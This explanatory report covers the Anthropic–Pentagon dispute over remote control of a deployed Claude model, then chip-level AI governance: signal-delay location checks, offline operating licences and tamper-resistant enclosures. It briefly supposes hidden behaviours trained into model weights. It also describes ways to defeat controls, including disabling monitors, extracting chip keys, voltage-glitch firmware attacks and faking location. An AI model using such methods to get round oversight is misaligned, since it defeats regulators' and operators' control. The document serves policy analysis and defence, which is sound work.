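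Beyond these layers, Anthropic can decide whether to supply the next version of Claude. It can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so the Pentagon has to take a new model to get any improvement. The old model keeps working, so the threat to withhold its successor is weak at first and grows stronger as the old model falls behind. The threat is also weaker if the Pentagon can switch to a competitor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

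A government may not always accept a developer's refusal. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He didn't do so.

### Why a kill switch would have made things worse for the Pentagon

Anthropic could have avoided some of these weaknesses by keeping remote control over the model, for example through a lease, but the Pentagon would then have had good reason to refuse the product. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

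Suppose Claude had run on a 30-day lease that Anthropic last renewed on February 24, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. If Anthropic had declined to renew it after the talks collapsed, Claude would have stopped working on March 26. The Pentagon had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched suppliers, so it would have lost the model about five months early, during what the appeals court called "an active military conflict".

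Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition, so Anthropic might well have renewed the lease. But a military planner can't depend on the goodwill of a company that the government is threatening with sanctions. The company might also change owners, go bankrupt or lose its signing keys to an intruder. An enemy that obtained those keys, or cut the connection needed to renew the lease, could switch off the model at a critical time.

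A six-month lease would probably give the Pentagon time to find a replacement, but it would also let the Pentagon use Claude for prohibited surveillance for up to six months after Anthropic found out. No lease length can both give the Pentagon a model that no outsider can take away and let Anthropic quickly enforce its restriction.

### What the courts decided

On March 26, Judge Lin in California issued the first ruling on control, which temporarily blocked the government's actions. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

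On April 8, however, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (*Order*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict. This interim decision didn't establish whether Anthropic could control a deployed model.

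Judge Lin addressed that question much more directly on August 27. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon deployed it, and that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as applying to covert acts, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

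Lin did not decide whether testing can find every hidden change. The government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and she pointed out that the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new model. She also left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's restrictions and buy from someone else.

The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this case involved a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He found that the supplier's motive didn't matter, because the statute concerns what it does to a product's function.

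On this reading, the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic had a kill switch. A fuller copy of ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

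The majority accepted Anthropic's training of Claude as a ground for excluding the company. This is awkward for developers because training is the one technical limit that still works after they have handed over a model and lost all access to it. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could perhaps make the same argument about the others. It would still have to meet the statute's other conditions, including that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

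The two rulings can both remain in effect because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision remained in effect after September 25, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in November.

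### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI struck a deal to supply its technology to the US military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. Amodei criticised the deal in an internal memo, which the news site The Information published and the government later cited in court. He dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater".

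Amodei was not a neutral critic, because his company had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival. Judge Lin quoted his criticism without assessing it, since her decision didn't depend on how OpenAI's safeguards worked. But his doubt is a good reason to check where a safety layer runs and who can change it, because both greatly affect how much control it gives the developer.

If OpenAI runs the layer on its own servers, it can block requests as in any hosted service, and the Pentagon would depend on OpenAI for every answer. OpenAI would then have the technical power that the Pentagon wrongly attributed to Anthropic, so the objection to a supplier's veto would be stronger than it was in Anthropic's case.

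If the layer runs on the Pentagon's servers and the Pentagon administers it, the military avoids that dependence but can also switch the layer off. To detect this, OpenAI would need attestation or on-site staff with security clearances. Staff can observe things that attestation doesn't measure, such as how an office uses the answers, but only while the Pentagon lets them on the site.

### Analysis: could attestation have satisfied both sides?

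Attestation could have addressed the Pentagon's original fear fairly well. The Pentagon would test a model, then record the hash of its weights and the measurement of a software image that has no remote login and no program for contacting Anthropic. If anyone later replaced the model or added remote access to the image, the Pentagon's own verifier would detect the change the next time the system started.

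This would be most useful where a contractor runs the servers. The Pentagon received Claude through other companies' platforms, so those companies may have access even though Anthropic doesn't. On servers that the Pentagon runs itself, with no outside connection, it could learn much of the same information by hashing the files and checking the network.

Some kinds of off-switch could work even on an isolated network. A program could contain a timer that stops the model on a certain date without an outside command. If the timer was part of the approved software, attestation wouldn't reveal it, so the Pentagon would have to read the source code and build the image itself.

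Nobody can read the weights in the same way. If Anthropic had trained a hidden behaviour into Claude before delivery, the hash would not change afterwards, so attestation does little to answer the government's second argument. Answering it depends on better testing or on trust in the developer.

Anthropic would have gained less. The hardware could give it signed evidence that the Pentagon was still running the approved model with the monitor switched on. But someone would have to carry that evidence out of a classified network, and even a short report might reveal how many machines the Pentagon uses and when it restarts them. The evidence also wouldn't show whether the Pentagon was using Claude for surveillance.

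To stop the model after a failed check, Anthropic would also need to control a key, and the ability to withhold that key is another form of kill switch. Attestation can either prove to the Pentagon that Anthropic lacks this control or help Anthropic use it, but it can't do both for the same model.

A more promising use would be to give the evidence to a third party. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. The Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee could assign an inspector with a security clearance to read them and investigate the highest ones. Attestation would assure the inspector that the office under investigation hadn't altered the monitor, though the scores would need separate protection against deletion.

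Anthropic would have no way to interrupt an operation, and the Pentagon wouldn't have to show a private company its prompts. The inspector could also question the analysts about their purpose, which no chip can detect. But the inspector would need a rule to enforce, so the Pentagon would first have to accept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that go beyond existing law. It refused to do so in February.

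## Location checks and operating licences for AI chips

The Pentagon objected to a supplier that might control AI remotely, but the US government wants suppliers of AI chips to have more of that control. Its export rules bar the most powerful American chips from China and some other countries, but smugglers get around them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China.

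A chip maker could check where its chips are, or it could build chips that stop or slow down without a valid licence. NVIDIA has begun to check locations, and Congress is close to requiring location checks. Operating licences for AI chips are still mostly proposals.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places.

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
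2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d can be at most

`d ≤ v × t / 2`

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

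Suppose a chip should be in a data centre in Singapore, next to a landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 ms over fibre. A reply after 3 ms means the chip is within 300 km, which rules out China. A smuggler could set up an ordinary computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, but without the chip's key, that computer would have to forward the challenge to Hainan and wait for the signature, which would still take at least 20 ms.

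Adding delay only makes a chip seem farther away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that regulators can treat an unusually slow reply as a warning and assume the worst. Network congestion also slows honest customers' replies, so a landmark should measure repeatedly and use the shortest time. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to its apparent distance, by up to 200 km for 2 ms.

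Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip with a satellite or microwave link could be up to 1,500 km away and still respond within 10 ms. A cautious verifier would use this speed, rather than that of a slower link, to calculate the chip's maximum distance.

A verifier can get a more precise estimate from typical internet delays, but that estimate is easier to manipulate. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a 10 ms reply might normally come from about 500 km away. An owner could rent dark fibre (cable that nobody else is using) and get the same reply time from 900 km away. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many landmarks and measurements, which makes it harder to fake one consistent location.

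An attacker who controls a landmark can report false times. An owner who extracts a chip's key, as in the physical attacks described earlier, can use it to answer location checks from an approved location while the chip is elsewhere.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of these distance limits on a cloud GPU. The measurements were consistent with the true data-centre location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, and comparison with the others exposed the error. Because two false locations were not ruled out, the method may not be precise enough near a border. If a data centre is 150 km from a restricted country, a measuring point next to the data centre must receive a reply within 1.5 ms to rule that country out.

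### What the checks miss

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that the method therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when much smuggling happens. A missing response is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, in a warehouse or in China. Some AI companies want to disconnect their most sensitive machines from the internet, which is another problem for the method.

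Avellar and Grunewald compare signal delay with other ways of locating chips. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Companies can forge documents |
| Video inspection | Medium | Companies can stage the scene or generate the video with AI |
| On-site inspection | High | It takes a lot of work, and companies can display dummy equipment |
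| Random return request | High | Embassies need trained staff and secure storage |
| Signal delay | High | It doesn't work until the chip is installed and connected |

In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A replica could not pass a location check because it has no key to sign the challenge with.

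Random return requests can cover chips that are switched off. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If a company has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips and the government asks for 50, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them is missing. The requests would add little to ordinary maintenance. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

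A location check can't stop someone in a restricted country from renting a chip abroad. The Standard reports that Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres with NVIDIA chips. Those chips would all pass a location check. Partly for this reason, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on chip shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026, and a separate bill would give the department authority over remote access.

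### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA first demonstrated its location technology privately. TRT World described it as optional software that customers would install. It uses the confidential-computing functions of NVIDIA's GPUs and estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was considering support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

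In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. According to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review, NVIDIA confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling.

NVIDIA went further on November 30, 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that will verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. It says the tool currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

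That is a large number for software that began as optional, but O'Gara and colleagues give the example of one leading developer that uses more than 100,000 GPUs to train a model. The new requirement also covers only some cloud companies, not every foreign buyer. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a chip will stop working if a customer removes the software, so NVIDIA's main leverage is probably that it can refuse further sales.

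### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks by law. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

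The bill lets companies use any technique that is "feasible and appropriate". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that this could include software, firmware, new hardware or on-site inspections. A later draft published by the House Rules Committee requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them. The new wording fits inspections better, since they aren't built into the chip.

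The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the final defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

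The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared the options in September. It concluded that checks by signal were the cheapest, according to Infobae, which gives no figures. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at less than $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmarks would cost $25 to $125 per GPU a year if they served only the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence now covers, and $2.50 to $12.50 if they served a million.

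### Objections from industry and China

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026, the association called the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had agreed privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA didn't confirm his account. The company now requires some customers to use its own location software, which makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible. However, a tool that covers 100,000 GPUs in cooperative data centres could still work poorly with millions of chips and owners who try to cheat.

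Some critics think location features would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that new flaws could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The risk depends heavily on the design. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, but a new program with access to the rest of the machine could give an attacker much more.

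In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI objects that one version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods". These would check what tasks a chip performs, which is much more intrusive than checking its location.

The industry also fears losing foreign customers. China's main cybersecurity regulator asked NVIDIA whether location features could be backdoors giving the US access to Chinese systems. NVIDIA denied this and said its chips contain no kill switches. Transformer points out that a delay-based check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since the check reveals to the landmark only which chip answered and how long it took.

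However, the customer has to trust NVIDIA's account of what its closed software does, and regular contact with NVIDIA's servers also shows when a machine is on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a more private method, in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and then certifies only that it is in an allowed area. This would improve privacy but would not ease China's suspicion of American hardware, because customers would still have to trust the chip.

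### How an operating licence works

The Chip Security Act would help the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlined a licensing system in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks whether the chip has approved, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid licence. If either were missing, the module would block the chip from operating. The chip maker or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

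This resembles the software leases described earlier, but the chip enforces the lease. An operator that bypasses a software lease by loading the weights into another program still needs a working chip.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that a firmware update could add to existing chips.

1. The operator sends the regulator the chip's identification number.
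2. The regulator signs a small file that contains this number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
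5. The meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie calls this offline licensing because the chip never has to contact the regulator. The operator of an isolated network can email its chips' numbers from another computer and carry the licences in by hand.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in just under seven days. In the simplest version, the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so an honest operator needs spare licences. An operator that saves six 30-day licences could keep a chip running for six months after the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

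Like the usage counters described earlier, the chip also needs memory that its owner can't reset. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses, which can't be restored once blown, but warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last about eight years with 30-day licences but less than two years with weekly ones. A chip without such memory could instead send the regulator a new request each time it starts.

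A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence runs out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A job that normally takes 30 days would then take more than eight years. There is a commercial precedent for licensing chips this way, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

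### Working out a compute budget

A licence can also limit the number of calculations. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a regulator wants to license it for 30 days of full use. The allowance would be

`10^15 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations`

Chips often wait for data. A licence that allows 30 days of calculations at full speed would last 75 days on a chip running at 40% of full speed. A licence measured in clock cycles would still run out after about 30 days, because the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because this first design is meant to switch chips on or off, not to control what they calculate.

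A budget for each chip doesn't limit the size of a model, because an operator can combine many chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. About 3,900 of these chips could reach that total in 30 days at full speed, and 1,000 could reach it in 116 days, without any chip exceeding its licence. A regulator that wants to limit a training run therefore has to add up the budgets of all the chips involved, even if they belong to different companies.

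CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a more direct limit that would allow fast connections only within a small group of chips. Training a large model usually needs fast connections between thousands of chips. But Ansari reports that companies have begun training models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. If this method works for much larger models, limits on connections will matter less.

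### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious project, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would let governments change the rules after the chips have been sold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors how the AI chip is used and checks this against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

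The guarantee processor could count operations across a whole group of chips, which would close the gap left by separate budgets. In the most secure version, it would sit in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so it wouldn't rely on the AI chip's own meter. One way to do this is to replace the chip's network card, which companies other than the chip maker might be able to do.

New rules would take effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them. For example, the US and China could agree that both must sign any change. Petrie and Aarne also want the design to be open source, so that each side can look for backdoors. The parties would have to be careful, though, because an update could change the rules for approving later updates, so one bad decision could remove a party's veto for good.

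A tamper-evident case may be enough to deter a company that fears being caught. It won't deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly, so the enclosure then has to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the chip before anyone can extract the keys or bypass the rules.

If each self-destructing enclosure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year, an honest operator with 10,000 chips would lose about ten a year. The enclosure also has to let heat out and allow for repairs.

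Firmware licences would be much less secure. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces a chip's firmware and then briefly disturbs the voltage as the chip checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware and ignore its licence from then on. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If so, firmware licences would still be useful against large smuggling operations, even if a skilled laboratory could unlock a few chips.

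### How soon chips could have these mechanisms

Estimates of when a mechanism will be ready differ because some cover only the time to build it, while others include the time to replace chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a longer timeline for location checks than Avellar and Grunewald do.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Source |
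| --- | --- | --- |
| Location checks by signal delay | About 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| The same, for international agreements | 2–4 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Licences through a firmware update | Up to 1 year | Petrie |
| Security module with strong tamper protection | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| FlexHEG built into most leading-edge chips in use | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

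The last estimate consists of one to four years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If chip makers had started when Petrie and Aarne published it in April 2025, they would have finished between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they also considered parts that could be added to existing chips.

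Petrie made the estimate for firmware licences in 2024 and assumed that chip makers would cooperate. In April 2026, Ansari still thought that licences needed more research before they could resist a determined government. Ansari rated software-based location checks as achievable in the near term, but considered a system in which several governments must approve a training run speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

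### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue unlimited licences for any chip that accepts that key. Someone who steals the chip maker's firmware key could do more damage, because they could sign malicious firmware that removes the licence check or disables honest customers' chips.

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Suppose three regulators each hold a key and a licence needs two signatures. A thief with one key can't forge a licence, and one regulator can't stop a chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder, because a thief would have to steal all three keys, but it would also let any one regulator shut down every chip, including those of honest users, by refusing to sign. Petrie also thinks chip makers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they have their own commercial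 interests.

Even a regulator that keeps its key could cause harm by refusing renewals to put pressure on another country. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because many governments won't accept that another state can stop their computers. A foreign army that depended on American licences would be in much the same position as the Pentagon would have been if Claude had run on a lease.

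CNAS doesn't support a remote switch that can stop a chip at any moment. A licence that expires on a known date at least gives the operator time to appeal or find another supplier. CNAS also warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor for the US government. Critics have compared the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that the act's text explicitly forbids such backdoors. That addresses the fear that the government will read customers' data, but Foster's licensing bill would raise the separate fear that the government will switch off their chips.

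### Why neither mechanism reveals a model's purpose

Like attestation, location checks and licence meters can't detect what a user intends. A laboratory training a model to design medicines and another training a similar model to design poisons can both pass every location check and use the same number of operations.

More detailed meters could show what kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers against operators that disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would give the same result for both laboratories, because both are training AI models. FlexHEG could also verify which data a developer used, but much of the same chemical data is useful for both medicines and poisons.

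A regulator could ask for the purpose on the licence application, as Petrie suggests, but the chip can't check the answer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat the use of a chip as a separate question that people have to investigate. An exporter can compare a customer's stated purpose with company records and ask why, for example, a furniture business needs 5,000 AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, and it would help even less with a genuine drug company that also had a secret weapons project.
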